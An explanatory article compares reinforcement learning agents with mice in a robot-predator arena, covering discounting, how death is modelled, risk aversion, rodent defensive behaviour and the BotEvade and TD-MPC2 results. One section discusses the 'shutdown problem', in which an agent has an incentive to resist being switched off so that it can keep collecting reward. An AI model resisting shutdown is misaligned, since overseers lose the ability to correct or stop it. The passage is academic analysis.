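# Self-preservation and risk avoidance in reinforcement learning agents, compared with predator avoidance in animals

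## What would self-preservation and risk avoidance be in a reinforcement learning agent?

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice crossing an arena that contained a robot predator with reinforcement learning agents that learned the same task in simulation. The mice hesitated, especially near the entrance, while the agents ran more or less straight for the goal. The paper reported "a remarkable lack of self-preservation instinct" in the agents. Whether that description fits depends on how such an agent learns and what "death" means in a simulation.

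### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical *reward*. The agent acts in an *environment*, here a simulated arena with obstacles, a goal and a predator. Time runs in steps, each a quarter of a second in the maze. At every step the environment is in some *state*, which includes the positions of the agent and the predator. The agent chooses an *action*, such as moving to a nearby point or staying put, and the environment passes to a new state and returns a reward. Han and colleagues gave +1 for reaching the goal without capture, −1 for capture and 0 for ordinary steps. Capture, which stands for death in the maze, happens when the predator comes close enough to fire a real or simulated air puff.

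The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action, or the probabilities of different actions, in each state. Training consists of many *episodes*, each a run of the task from the start until the agent reaches the goal, is captured or hits the time limit (300 steps in the maze). Over these episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to bring more reward.

"More reward" has an exact meaning, the expected discounted return:

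$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that multiplies the value of a future reward once for each step of delay. Han and colleagues set it at 0.995, so a goal ten steps away is worth $0.995^{10} \approx 0.951$ now, and a capture five steps away is worth about −0.975. If a policy reaches the goal in ten steps four times out of five and otherwise runs into the predator after five steps, and capture ends the run, its expected return is 0.8 × 0.951 − 0.2 × 0.975, or about 0.566.

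*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) gives the standard definitions of value and Q-value. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value. The prospect of capture can affect such an agent's choices only by changing its Q-values.

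People usually read the discount factor $\gamma$ as impatience. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) uses a mathematically equivalent reading, in which $\gamma$ is the probability of "staying alive" from one step to the next. At 0.995, the agent behaves as if everything had a 1 in 200 chance of stopping at each step, which gives it an expected 200 steps, or fifty seconds. Every discounted agent therefore already has a kind of mortality. But this hazard is the same everywhere and no action lowers it, so the agent learns to hurry rather than to be cautious. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when runs end in success or failure, a discounted agent maximises a version of its chance of success that gives early successes more weight. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes this bias.

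### What dying amounts to in a simulation

Nothing in the formula is death. The designer has to put it in, and can do so in several ways.

The most direct method is a penalty, like the −1 for capture. AgarCL, a simulated world in which other players can eat the agent, has a setting for this penalty. Its default is zero, according to AgarCL's *Environment Details*, so being eaten carries no penalty of its own unless someone changes the setting. A separate setting determines whether play is episodic or continuing. Geibel and Wysotzki note that with a high enough penalty, an optimal policy will in general avoid the dangerous states, but they object that the designer still does not know how likely the disaster remains.

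Death can also be the end of the episode, after which the agent receives no more reward. How bad that is depends entirely on the reward it would otherwise have received. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a very simple case in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. If every step gives a reward of +1, the agent should keep moving between the two states for as long as it can, but if every step gives −1, it should end the episode at once. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

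Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and show that for a reward maximiser this is equivalent to permanently entering a state where the reward is always 0. If all rewards are zero or above, and some other action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is therefore enough to make an agent that avoids death seek it. For an agent that could not die, the same shift would not change which policy is best.

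Ending the episode therefore deprives the agent only of later reward, which in the maze is never more than the discounted +1 for the goal. As Han and colleagues describe capture, the agent both receives the −1 and forfeits the +1. Other research combines penalties and lost reward differently. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sorted 178 dangers from 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning. Only 47 of them put the goal out of the agent's reach, including falls and crashes that restart the run. Another 74 caused the agent some loss but let it continue, and it could recover from the remaining 57 without loss.

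After an episode ends, the agent runs again. For example, when a robot crashes, the program resets the environment to a new starting state, as described in *Basic Usage*, the manual for Gym, a common toolkit for building such environments. The signal that marks the crash can also mark a success or an expired time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those used only for training, and shows that confusing them leads to worse policies.

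Several writers attribute agents' carelessness to this reset. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent that loses an Atari game just returns to the start, so it has no strong incentive to explore carefully. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls these events "suspensions" rather than deaths, although a very low reward afterwards can teach agents to avoid them. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "mortal" for agents that face states from which no outside reset brings them back. Han and colleagues use the same idea when they suggest that standard agents lack an explicit notion of mortality.

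The argument is sound about learning but weaker about what the agent ends up valuing. In the usual episodic set-up, the return stops at the terminal state and excludes the rewards of the next run, so death is already final as far as the objective goes. The reset does let the agent die thousands of times and learn from each death, which no mouse can do. Permanent death would not by itself make a learner careful. Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, an idealised agent that has to learn what its environment is like. Since it can never observe its own death, every deadly risk that it happens to survive raises its confidence that the world is safe.

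### Danger avoidance, risk aversion and two kinds of self-preservation

"Self-preservation instinct" runs together things that can come apart.

*Danger avoidance* is behaviour that lowers the chance of harm, whatever produces it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games and a few other environments without using any score. The agents were rewarded only for surprise, so the worse an agent predicted what came next, the larger its reward. The study also removed the end-of-episode signal and let the return continue through each restart, so that death was "just another transition". The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the opening of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Dying stopped neither the agent nor its reward, although the paper describes an agent staying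 alive in order to be curious. If the opening had been the most surprising part of the game, the same objective would have favoured dying.

*Risk aversion* is a preference for less variable outcomes. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* uses the standard illustration, a choice between one unit of food every time and an even chance of two units or none, which give the same average. An animal that prefers the sure unit is risk averse, one that prefers the gamble is risk seeking, and one that has no preference is risk neutral. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* points out that "risk" in this research means variance, not predators.

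A standard agent maximises expected return, so it is risk neutral, but it will still avoid a large enough penalty. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05, while a detour always gives 0.9. The shortcut's expected reward is 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, so the agent takes the detour even though it is indifferent to variability in returns.

A risk-averse agent can still choose its own capture. One classic kind maximises the expected return minus $k$ times its variance. Suppose it must choose between certain capture, worth −1, and a dash that ends at +1 four times in five and at −1 otherwise. The dash has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. With $k = 3$, the dash scores 0.6 − 1.92 = −1.32, which is less than −1, so the agent picks certain capture. Geibel and Wysotzki found a milder form of this in a small grid world, where a policy that headed for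 the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal. They therefore define risk as the probability of entering a dangerous state rather than as variance.

*Self-preservation* means acting to keep oneself in existence or operation, and it can be an end or a means. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, made it the end. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of surviving that step, so that collecting reward and staying alive are the same task. In the test world, a grid of three squares by three, the agent has a battery that loses one point per step. Eating one kind of object recharges it by five points; eating the other kind halves the chance of survival. At first the agent does not know which is which. It therefore has survival as its whole objective and no danger avoidance yet, and may well eat the wrong thing.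 (The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so if death simply stopped the count, this reward would make an early death attractive, for the reason that Martin and colleagues proved. Yoshida's objective escapes the trap because it adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps.)

An agent can preserve itself as a means to other rewards, without being rewarded for survival itself, because it must still exist to receive any later reward. This reasoning underlies the "shutdown problem", which Martin and colleagues describe as the worry that an intelligent agent's drive to preserve itself would give it an incentive to resist being switched off. Their idealised agent places no value on existence itself. It avoids death while positive rewards lie ahead and seeks death once somebody has shifted the rewards below zero.

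Han and colleagues recorded movement in the maze, which is primarily evidence about danger avoidance. A straight run past a predator could come from an agent that has every reason to survive as a means to its goal and has judged the danger worth accepting. It could equally come from an agent that has misjudged the danger.

### Hidden predators and the price of looking

So far the agent has known what state it is in, but in the maze it does not. The predator starts each run at a random place outside the agent's view, and the agent observes the predator's position only while the predator is in sight. This is called *partial observability*. In the formal treatment that Yoshida sets out, the agent cannot access the environment's true state. It receives an observation whose probability depends on that state, and has to infer the rest from its past observations and actions. For example, an empty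 corridor and a corridor with a predator behind the next obstacle look the same from the entrance, but they may call for opposite actions.

Waiting to find out where a predator is delays the reward, and the discount factor makes a delayed reward worth less. Suppose that two routes of equal length lead to the goal and the predator is equally likely to be on either one. An agent that sets off at once gets +1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages to 0 (ignoring the discount for the walk itself). If it waits four steps, which is one second, sees where the predator is and takes the other route, it gets $0.995^4 \approx 0.980$. Even when the predator is seldom on the route the agent would have taken, waiting is better as long as that chance is above roughly 1 in 100.

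The sum assumes that waiting is safe and that one look is enough, but neither is certain in the maze. When the robot loses sight of its prey, it heads for randomly chosen spots that it cannot currently see. The agent's last sighting of the robot is therefore soon out of date, and the robot may come upon an agent that is standing still.

Looking at the predator is also less useful to an agent that cannot remember what it saw. Han and colleagues list their agents' inputs as the agent's own position and heading, the predator's position when visible, the distance to the goal, and whether the predator has fired its puff. They do not list earlier sightings. An agent that acts on these inputs alone loses track of the predator when the predator goes behind an obstacle, while a mouse may remember which way it went. The agents could have paused, since one of the three numbers in each action sets whether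 the agent stays put, but it is less clear that they would have learned as much from pausing as a mouse does.

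## How do rodents assess and avoid the danger of a predator?

Rodents have several defences against predators, including pausing to look. Which defence a mouse or rat uses depends largely on how near the danger seems. The psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester set out this idea in 1988 as a scale of *predatory imminence*. An animal is low on the scale when it is somewhere predators sometimes visit, higher when it has detected one, and at the top when an attack is seconds away or has begun.

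### From looking to fleeing

When the threat is low, rodents mostly reorganise their daily routine. *The Risky Closed Economy* describes experiments in which rats leave a nest to press levers for food in a zone where they may get a shock. The rats change the pattern of their meals, even though no predator is in sight and they are unharmed most of the time.

When a rodent detects signs of a predator but does not know where the predator is or what it is doing, it begins *risk assessment*, gathering information about the possible threat before acting. Caroline Blanchard and colleagues argued in 2011 that risk assessment is an evolved process for detecting and analysing threats, and so a defence in its own right. The animal scans, pauses and edges forward while staying ready to retreat. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* describes two postures that experimenters count.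 In the *stretched approach posture*, the mouse stretches forward and stays still, and in *stretched approaching*, it moves towards the threat with its body stretched out. Experimenters often use a rat to prompt these postures, since rats kill mice, and keep it anaesthetised or behind wire. Mice that met a dummy rat showed fewer stretched postures, less freezing and less avoidance than mice that met a live, anaesthetised rat.

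Once a predator is close, a rodent mainly chooses between freezing and fleeing. Freezing makes a mouse harder to see, at least for predators that hunt by detecting movement, while fleeing reveals its position but may get it to shelter. The choice depends on more than the predator's distance. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, the same visual threat made mice flee when they expected to find a shelter and freeze when they did not. The mice had worked out the direction of the shelter before they started running, so this fast reaction relied on memory of their surroundings.

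### What is innate and what mice learn in minutes

The best evidence for an inborn defence comes from the looming test, which Yilmaz and Meister (2013) introduced in *Rapid innate defensive responses of mice to looming visual stimuli*. A dark disk expands rapidly on a grey screen, imitating a descending hawk or owl. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* describes how laboratory mice run or freeze. They can react within a quarter of a second, which according to *The neural circuits of innate fear* leaves time for only limited processing in the brain.

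Even this reaction varies with the circumstances. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped on 75% of trials when the disk appeared overhead but on only 53% when it appeared on a screen at the side. They also took longer to respond to the disk at the side, typically 1.79 seconds compared with 0.45 seconds for the disk overhead. Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022) found in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* that housing also affects escape. Mice housed alone for two to seven days fled on 95% of trials, while mice that lived in a group fled on 58%.

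An animal fleeing a predator has to choose a good route. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) put mice on raised platforms joined by runways, with a shelter at the far end. The mice explored for about ten minutes, making only about four complete trips between the shelter and the threat platform, where the researchers then frightened them with looming disks or noise. When the two routes were equally long, the mice chose each equally often. When one was about one and a half times as long as the other, they took the shorter one on 73% of trials, and when it was just over twice as long, on 83%. They also preferred routes that started out more directly towards the shelter.

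Mice showed these preferences the first time they met a threat, and the preferences did not grow stronger with practice. Claudi and colleagues conclude that the mice had learned the layout by exploring but had not needed to learn which kind of route to prefer. When the researchers swapped the long and short sides and let the mice explore again, the mice's preference switched sides too.

The same study trained reinforcement learning agents on a simulated copy of one of these arenas, with a reward at the shelter. When the agents could explore freely for up to 125,000 steps, all the algorithms learned to reach the shelter. The researchers then restricted the agents to the paths that real mice had taken while exploring, which averaged 754 steps. An agent using Q-learning, which adjusts its Q-values from experience without building a model of the world, never learned to reach the shelter. Two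 algorithms that made more use of the arena's structure learned to reach it from more than half of the mouse paths, and then nearly always took the shorter arm. Even these agents had an advantage over the mice, because the researchers used the reward to mark the shelter as valuable, whereas the mice sought it out unprompted.

Mice can also learn that an alarming sight is harmless. Lenzi and colleagues showed mice 24 looming disks, one every 40 seconds, gradually increasing the contrast. Afterwards the mice did not flee on 97% of test trials, and the four mice tested two weeks later still ignored the disk. The trained mice still fled from a sudden noise in the same place as readily as untrained mice did, and retreated from a live cricket just as often, so they had not become generally fearless.

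A recent escape seems to make a mouse slower to accept that a looming disk is safe. Mice that had fled from three disks within the 12 minutes before training fled on 72% of later tests. Mice without that earlier fright fled on 3%, although they had seen fewer disks in total, so simple fatigue with the stimulus does not explain why mice flee less after training. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* reports that learning can both extinguish the response to the disk and bring it back.

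### Trading food against safety

An animal that fled from every possible danger would starve. In 1986 the biologists Ronald Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill proposed an economic theory of when prey should flee. They argued that prey often see a predator well before they run, and that they run when the danger of staying outweighs what they would lose by leaving. Many researchers had previously assumed that prey flee as soon as they detect a predator.

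Write $d$ for the distance to the predator, $S(d)$ for the cost of staying and $F(d)$ for the cost of fleeing. The cost of staying, which is mainly the risk of death, rises as the predator comes closer. The cost of fleeing is mainly the food or other opportunity that the animal gives up. The best distance at which to flee, $d^*$, is where the two are equal:

$$S(d^*) = F(d^*)$$

Suppose the remaining food is worth 1 to an animal and its life is worth 200 on the same scale. The animal should leave once staying to finish the food would raise its chance of dying by more than 1 in 200. A hungrier animal values the food more, so it lets the predator come closer. An animal far from its burrow has a longer run to safety and should leave earlier. An animal that keeps feeding while a predator approaches may therefore be fully aware of the danger.

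Choi and Kim (2010), in *Amygdala regulates risk of predation in rats foraging*, studied this trade-off in the laboratory. According to the University of Washington's *Neuroscience of instinct* (2010), they kept male rats on restricted food for several days and trained them to leave a nest and fetch food pellets placed at various distances. Then they added an alligator-shaped robot, built partly from LEGO, which surged at the rats and snapped its jaws. Rats in this task show clear signs of apprehension and wait about 20 seconds at the edge of the arena before setting out, according to *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision*, a review of research on fear.

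When Choi and Kim inactivated the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, the rats ignored the robot and still went for the food. This shows that a hungry rat's caution depends on more than its appetite and its ability to move about. According to the review, later recordings from neurons in part of the amygdala do not fit the obvious explanation for the result, which is that the amygdala signals the threat and so produces the defence.

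In a later version of the task, described in *‘Fearful-place’ coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network*, four rats fetched every pellet before the robot appeared but only 3.6% while it was there. Their average time to approach the food rose from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds, then fell to 3.0 once the robot had gone. The robot lunged every time a rat came near the pellet, so the low success rate reflects the unusually high danger as well as the rats' readiness to give up the food.

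Rats that can choose where to feed can reduce the danger without going hungry. In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), rats chose between a preferred reward and a standard one at different locations, and shifted to the safer option when they faced a robot predator. *The Risky Closed Economy* describes a similar result with two levers, one close to the nest and one far from it. Healthy rats that had at first preferred the far lever switched to the near one when shocks began, but rats with amygdala damage did not.

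However, rodents can forage slowly for reasons other than fear. *Estimating foraging behavior in rodents using a modified paradigm* found that female rats generally took longer than males to finish foraging when a robot was in view, but they seemed to take longer without the robot as well. Experimenters need to know how the same animals behave without a predator before they can attribute a delay to its presence.

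### An arena with places to hide

Many of these robot experiments take place in a narrow space with the predator at one end, so the animal can do little except advance or retreat. Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, built a larger arena with obstacles and a robot that could hunt through it. Han and colleagues later simulated the BotEvade task used in this arena for their agents.

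The arena is a hexagon 2.34 metres across at its widest, with a floor of 331 hexagonal cells about 11 centimetres apart, slightly more than the body length of a mouse. Magnets can hold an obstacle 17.7 centimetres tall on any cell. For the main experiment, the experimenters placed obstacles at random on roughly one cell in nine, which gave the mice both long views and hiding places. This layout scored 0.74 on the study's measure of how much sight lines vary. A typical patch of savanna in satellite images scored 0.80, and several classic laboratory mazes scored between 0 and 0.17.

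Each mouse started in a chamber on one side of the arena and had to cross to a chamber on the other, where it got water. It then returned through a passage outside the arena, which had another water spout at its end, and could start again. The researchers restricted the animals' water until they weighed 75% of their initial weight, so the mice had a strong reason to keep crossing. White noise hid the sound of the robot, and the researchers wiped the arena with ethanol between mice to remove smells, so a mouse had to find the robot by sight. Mice often startled when they came round an obstacle and met the robot.

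The robot had no camera of its own. Four cameras above the arena tracked both it and the mouse, and a computer worked out whether an obstacle lay between them. The robot then followed these rules:

- Before each run it drove to a cell far from the entrance and out of the mouse's sight. It started moving once the mouse had entered and the door had closed behind it.
- While the mouse was in view, the robot chased it. Freezing gave the mouse no protection, because the robot could detect a motionless mouse as easily as a moving one.
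- While the mouse was out of view, the robot searched hidden cells at random.
- When the mouse came within 32 centimetres, the robot fired two puffs of carbon dioxide, each lasting about a tenth of a second. It then had to wait at least half a second before it could fire again.

An exception favoured cautious mice by letting them look out from close beside an obstacle for up to half a second before the robot gave chase. A puff did not end the run, so a mouse that had blundered into the robot could still escape and go on to the water.

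Eight mice, four female and four male, went through the same four phases in half-hour sessions each weekday. They first learned to run between the water spouts in a corridor, which took most of them one day. They then practised in the arena with its obstacles but without the robot until the number of crossings levelled off. In the third phase, the robot was present until the number levelled off again and then for two more days. Finally, the mice ran for five days without the robot. The whole sequence took up to 22 days and produced 6,678 runs.

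The mice had to learn that the robot was dangerous. In a pilot test with two other mice, Lai and colleagues let the robot chase them with its air puff switched off. The mice sometimes climbed on top of it and rode around. A second or two after coming within range, they were typically 25.5 centimetres from the robot. With the puff switched on, the typical distance rose to 93.0 centimetres. A looming shadow, by contrast, frightens a mouse before any experience of harm.

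### How the robot changed the mice's runs

The main comparison is between the phase with the robot and the five days after its removal. The shortest possible path across the arena was 234 centimetres. A pause is a period of at least half a second in which the mouse stayed within a circle with a radius of 2.5 centimetres.

| Measure | With the robot | After its removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs per half-hour session | 26.8 | 57.3 |
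| Path length | 418 cm | 340 cm |
| Groups of similar routes per mouse | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Distance of a run from the nearest group | 17.3 cm | 8.0 cm |
| Average speed | 98.5 cm/s | 119.2 cm/s |
| Pauses near the entrance, per run | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Length of a pause inside the arena | 1.5 s | 1.1 s |
| Pauses longer than two seconds, per run | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the robot present, the mice made fewer than half as many runs, took longer and more varied routes, and stopped more. All these differences were statistically significant. The researchers measured variety with a program that sorted each mouse's runs into groups of similar routes. A rise from one group to four means the mice had adopted new routes, and the greater distance from the nearest group means they also strayed further from their usual ones.

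The number of runs is the most striking figure but the hardest to interpret. It works out at about 67 seconds per run with the robot and 31 without it. On these averages, the extra 78 centimetres of path would take a mouse less than a second, and the extra pauses would add a few seconds more. Some of the remaining half-minute was probably hesitation before entering the arena. But the entrance door also stayed shut until the robot had returned to its starting place, which would have delayed even a mouse that didn't hesitate. At the robot's average speed of 24.1 centimetres per second, a straight drive across the arena takes about ten seconds.

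The order of the phases also complicates the comparison. Every mouse completed the phase with the robot before the phase in which it was removed, so by the last phase it had had more practice and knew the arena better. Compared with the earlier training phase, which had no robot, the mice paused significantly more at the entrance and inside the arena once the robot appeared. For the number of runs, path length, route variety and speed, Lai and colleagues report a significant difference only between the robot phase and the phase after its removal. The pauses are therefore the strongest evidence that the robot itself made the mice more hesitant.

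The researchers also examined 178 occasions when the robot fired its puffs. They counted a mouse as fleeing if, one second later, it was further from the robot than in 97.5% of randomly chosen moments without an attack. By this test, the mice fled after 74.7% of attacks. Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they describe escape on "nearly every encounter". The mice may still have been frightened by some of the other attacks, since a mouse that froze or ducked behind a nearby obstacle would not have met the test.

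The robot's puff of gas cannot kill a mouse, but Lai and colleagues argue that the mice rarely stayed within its reach, so for all they knew its attack could be lethal. This argument is weaker for a mouse that had already felt the puff several times without being hurt. If that mouse kept fleeing, this shows that it found the puff unpleasant enough to avoid, but not that it was fleeing to save its life.

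### Walls, obstacles and the robot's absence

Rodents tend to keep close to walls, a habit called *thigmotaxis* that researchers often read as a sign of anxiety. In BotEvade, thigmotaxis depended on both the robot and the obstacles. Lai and colleagues removed all the obstacles from the arena and tested two more mice. These mice took varied routes across the open floor until the robot was introduced, then ran fast along the north or south wall.

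In the arena with obstacles, the eight main mice took varied routes through the middle while the robot was there, then largely went back to two routes along the walls after it was removed. Wall-following was a response to danger in the open arena, but it was the ordinary way across the arena with obstacles once the danger had gone, so it does not reliably show how afraid a mouse is. The comparison is limited because only two mice ran in the open arena, for two days with the robot, and both had already met it among obstacles.

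Obstacles alone can change how rodents move. *Locomotor activity in common spiny mice (Acomys cahirinuse)* found that spiny mice in an empty, lit arena kept mainly to the corners and walls, and travelled significantly further after the researchers added stones. In the dark, the stones made no difference. The study suggests that stones make the animals feel secure, help them find their way, or both. Cover may also have encouraged the BotEvade mice to leave the walls when the robot was hunting them.

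### Peeking and baiting

The averages leave out the mice's most elaborate behavior. In one run, a mouse set off along a familiar path and found the robot blocking the exit. It retreated, stopped between two obstacles and stretched its head out far enough to see the robot while keeping most of its body hidden, which Lai and colleagues call *peeking*. Then it took another route, well away from the robot, and reached the water. Peeking closely resembles the stretched postures that mice adopt near a rat. Under the robot's rules, a brief look was safe.

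*Baiting* involved more steps. A mouse came out to where the robot could see it, went back towards the entrance and waited. The robot followed. The mouse might repeat this several times, until the robot was close to the entrance and far from the exit, which the mouse needed to reach. The mouse then dashed past the robot, usually along the north wall.

Lai and colleagues saw both behaviours in all eight mice, but they identified them by eye. Their detailed examples are 15 peeking runs and 10 baiting runs, which they picked by hand and describe as a small part of what they saw. They do not give a rate for either behaviour. The mice also peeked after the robot had been removed, so peeking does not necessarily mean that a mouse had just seen a threat. The mouse may have been checking whether the robot had come back.

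Lai and colleagues suspect that the mice were planning, using an internal model of where the robot would go next. In one run the robot stood still, and the mouse repeatedly peeked, approached and retreated, as if the robot had not done what the mouse expected. But the researchers also offer a simpler explanation for baiting. A mouse might head for the goal, meet the robot, freeze in fear, and flee by another route once the robot came too close. The robot would then end up near the entrance even if the mouse had not intended to lure it there.

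Wild mice may offer a parallel. *Catch me if you can* recorded striped field mice near Warsaw that ran into a test chamber while being chased by another mouse and evaded it with what the study calls a "deceptive dodge". The study suggests that this may be intentional deception, but here too, the misleading movement could have come from a plan or from a quick reaction.

Baiting also depends on the mouse being able to outrun the robot. Lai and colleagues put the robot's speed at about a third of the mouse's, whereas real predators are often faster than mice. In earlier tests with faster robots, the researchers noticed the mice tended to react more simply, for example by running along the walls.

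## What did mice and agents do in the same predator maze?

The first programs to face a robot predator in the hexagonal arena were two planning programs that did not learn from reward. In 2022, researchers compared them with two mice, which survived 86% of their 230 runs. In 2025, Han and colleagues put trained agents into a simulated copy of the arena. Those agents succeeded almost as often as mice but crossed the arena very differently.

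### Programs that plan without learning

A planning program simulates what could happen next, makes the most promising move, takes a new observation and starts again. POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) is a widely used algorithm for doing this when something important is out of sight. It keeps a collection of possible positions for the predator, all consistent with its observations so far. It then picks one of these positions and simulates a *branch*, which is a series of its own moves and the predator's responses. After simulating many branches, POMCP makes the move with the best average outcome.

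Looking ahead can take a lot of computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. In simulation, POMCP needed about 175,000 branches to survive as often as the mice, while a second algorithm, TLPPO, needed only about 100. The researchers designed TLPPO using earlier theory about when planning a route is worthwhile for an animal.

Against the real robot, the programs had to choose their moves quickly, which left time for about 1,000 branches. That was ten times what TLPPO had needed in simulation but less than 1% of what POMCP had. Each program made 100 runs. Both could complete the task, but only TLPPO survived about as often as the mice.

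Both programs started with a map of the walls and obstacles and a model of how the predator moves, both of which the mice had to learn. The researchers deliberately had the programs carry nothing over from one run to the next, because real prey cannot learn from an encounter that kills it. The comparison therefore shows that, with a good model of the predator and a modest amount of planning, a program can survive as often as the mice did. It does not show whether a program could learn to avoid the predator by trial and error. Survival rates also do not distinguish between prey that waited, hid or outran the robot.

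### The simulated arena

Han and colleagues built their simulation with Gymnasium, the successor to the Gym toolkit. The simulation has the same hexagonal grid as the physical arena, and its predator chases and searches by the same basic rules as the robot. The simulated prey and predator move at speeds scaled to the average speeds of the mice and the robot in the physical trials, where the robot was much slower than the mice.

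In the simulation, the predator captures its prey within 0.1 arena diameters. Han and colleagues give this distance as 27.5 centimetres, but it would be about 23 centimetres in the 2.34-metre-wide arena that Lai and colleagues report. Lai and colleagues' robot fired its puffs at 32 centimetres, so a close pass that counted as an escape in the simulation could count as a capture with the robot.

The agent observes ten numbers at each step. Han and colleagues list inputs that account for only seven or eight of them, depending on whether the predator's position includes its heading, and do not specify the rest. The agent's action consists of three numbers. Two are the coordinates of the point it should move to, and if the third is above 0.5, the agent stays where it is.

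Han and colleagues made the reward for reaching the goal (+1) and the penalty for capture (−1) equal in size because they considered both the water and the air puff fairly mild. This is more plausible for the puff than for the water, since the mice in the physical experiment had lost a quarter of their weight from lack of water.

The quarter-second steps fit evidence that rodents make roughly two to five decisions a second as they navigate. The 300-step limit caps a run at 75 seconds. Training lasts 100,000 steps, or almost seven hours of simulated time. That would be about 14,000 runs if every run were as short as those of the finished agents, but early runs were probably longer, so the true number is likely lower. The eight mice that Lai and colleagues tested made about 835 runs each, many of them without the robot.

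### How the agents learned and planned

The main agents used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Its name combines *temporal difference learning*, a way of estimating future reward, with *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps, carries out only the first and then plans again. TD-MPC2 has five learned parts:

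- An encoder, $z = h(s)$, turns the observation $s$ into a compact internal description $z$.
- A dynamics model, $z' = d(z, a)$, predicts the next description after action $a$.
- A reward predictor, $R(z, a)$, estimates the immediate reward.
- A value predictor, $Q(z, a)$, estimates the action's Q-value.
- A policy, $p(z)$, proposes an action.

During training, the program stores every step in a memory called a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draws batches of 512 from it. It adjusts the model to make its predictions of the next description and reward more accurate. It also moves each Q-value towards a target:

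$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$$

This is the reward just received plus the Q-value of what the agent would do next, discounted by $\gamma = 0.995$. At first, a capture lowers only the Q-value of the action immediately before it. That lower value then enters the targets for earlier actions, and repeated updates spread the effect back towards the entrance. An agent can therefore learn that a route is dangerous well before the point where the predator usually catches it. The program also adjusts the policy to favour actions with high Q-values, but leaves some randomness so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

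To choose a move, the program samples many short sequences of actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead. In the maze, a sequence is three actions long, and its score is:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{2} \gamma^{h} R(z_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) + \gamma^{3} Q(z_{t+3}, a_{t+3})$$

The sum covers the predicted rewards over the next three steps, and the final term estimates all later rewards. The program shifts its sampling towards the sequences that score best, repeats this several times and then carries out the first action. It runs the whole procedure again at the next step.

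The three steps that the agent plans ahead last only three-quarters of a second. Han and colleagues estimate that a mouse needs two to three seconds, or 8 to 12 steps, to reach the goal without waiting. The agent therefore cannot plan explicitly for a one-second wait followed by a detour, and will wait only if waiting already has a higher Q-value. Its dynamics model predicts a single next description for each action, whereas POMCP tries out many possible positions for a hidden predator. A TD-MPC2 agent can account for the risk from an unseen predator only through its Q-values, which average that risk over the runs it has experienced.

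### How their runs compared

The table defines each measure and gives Han and colleagues' results for mice and for the standard TD-MPC2 agents, before any changes to make the agents more cautious.

| Measure | Definition | Mice | Agents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Success | Share of runs that reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Arena covered | Share of the available space that the runs visited | 77% | 21.3% |
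| Wall-following | Share of runs with over 70% of positions within 0.1 units of the wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Waiting at the start | Share of runs with "distance changes under 0.1 units" within the first six steps | 27.7% | 0% |
| Episode length | Average number of steps, for runs of 5 to 50 steps | 14.04 | 7.09 |

The success rates are close, with the agents failing about one run in five and the mice about one in seven. Han and colleagues do not give a margin of error for either rate, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. The agents reached the goal in most runs, so "reckless" here cannot mean that they usually got caught. In the example runs that Han and colleagues describe, the agents avoided the predator only when they were already near the goal.

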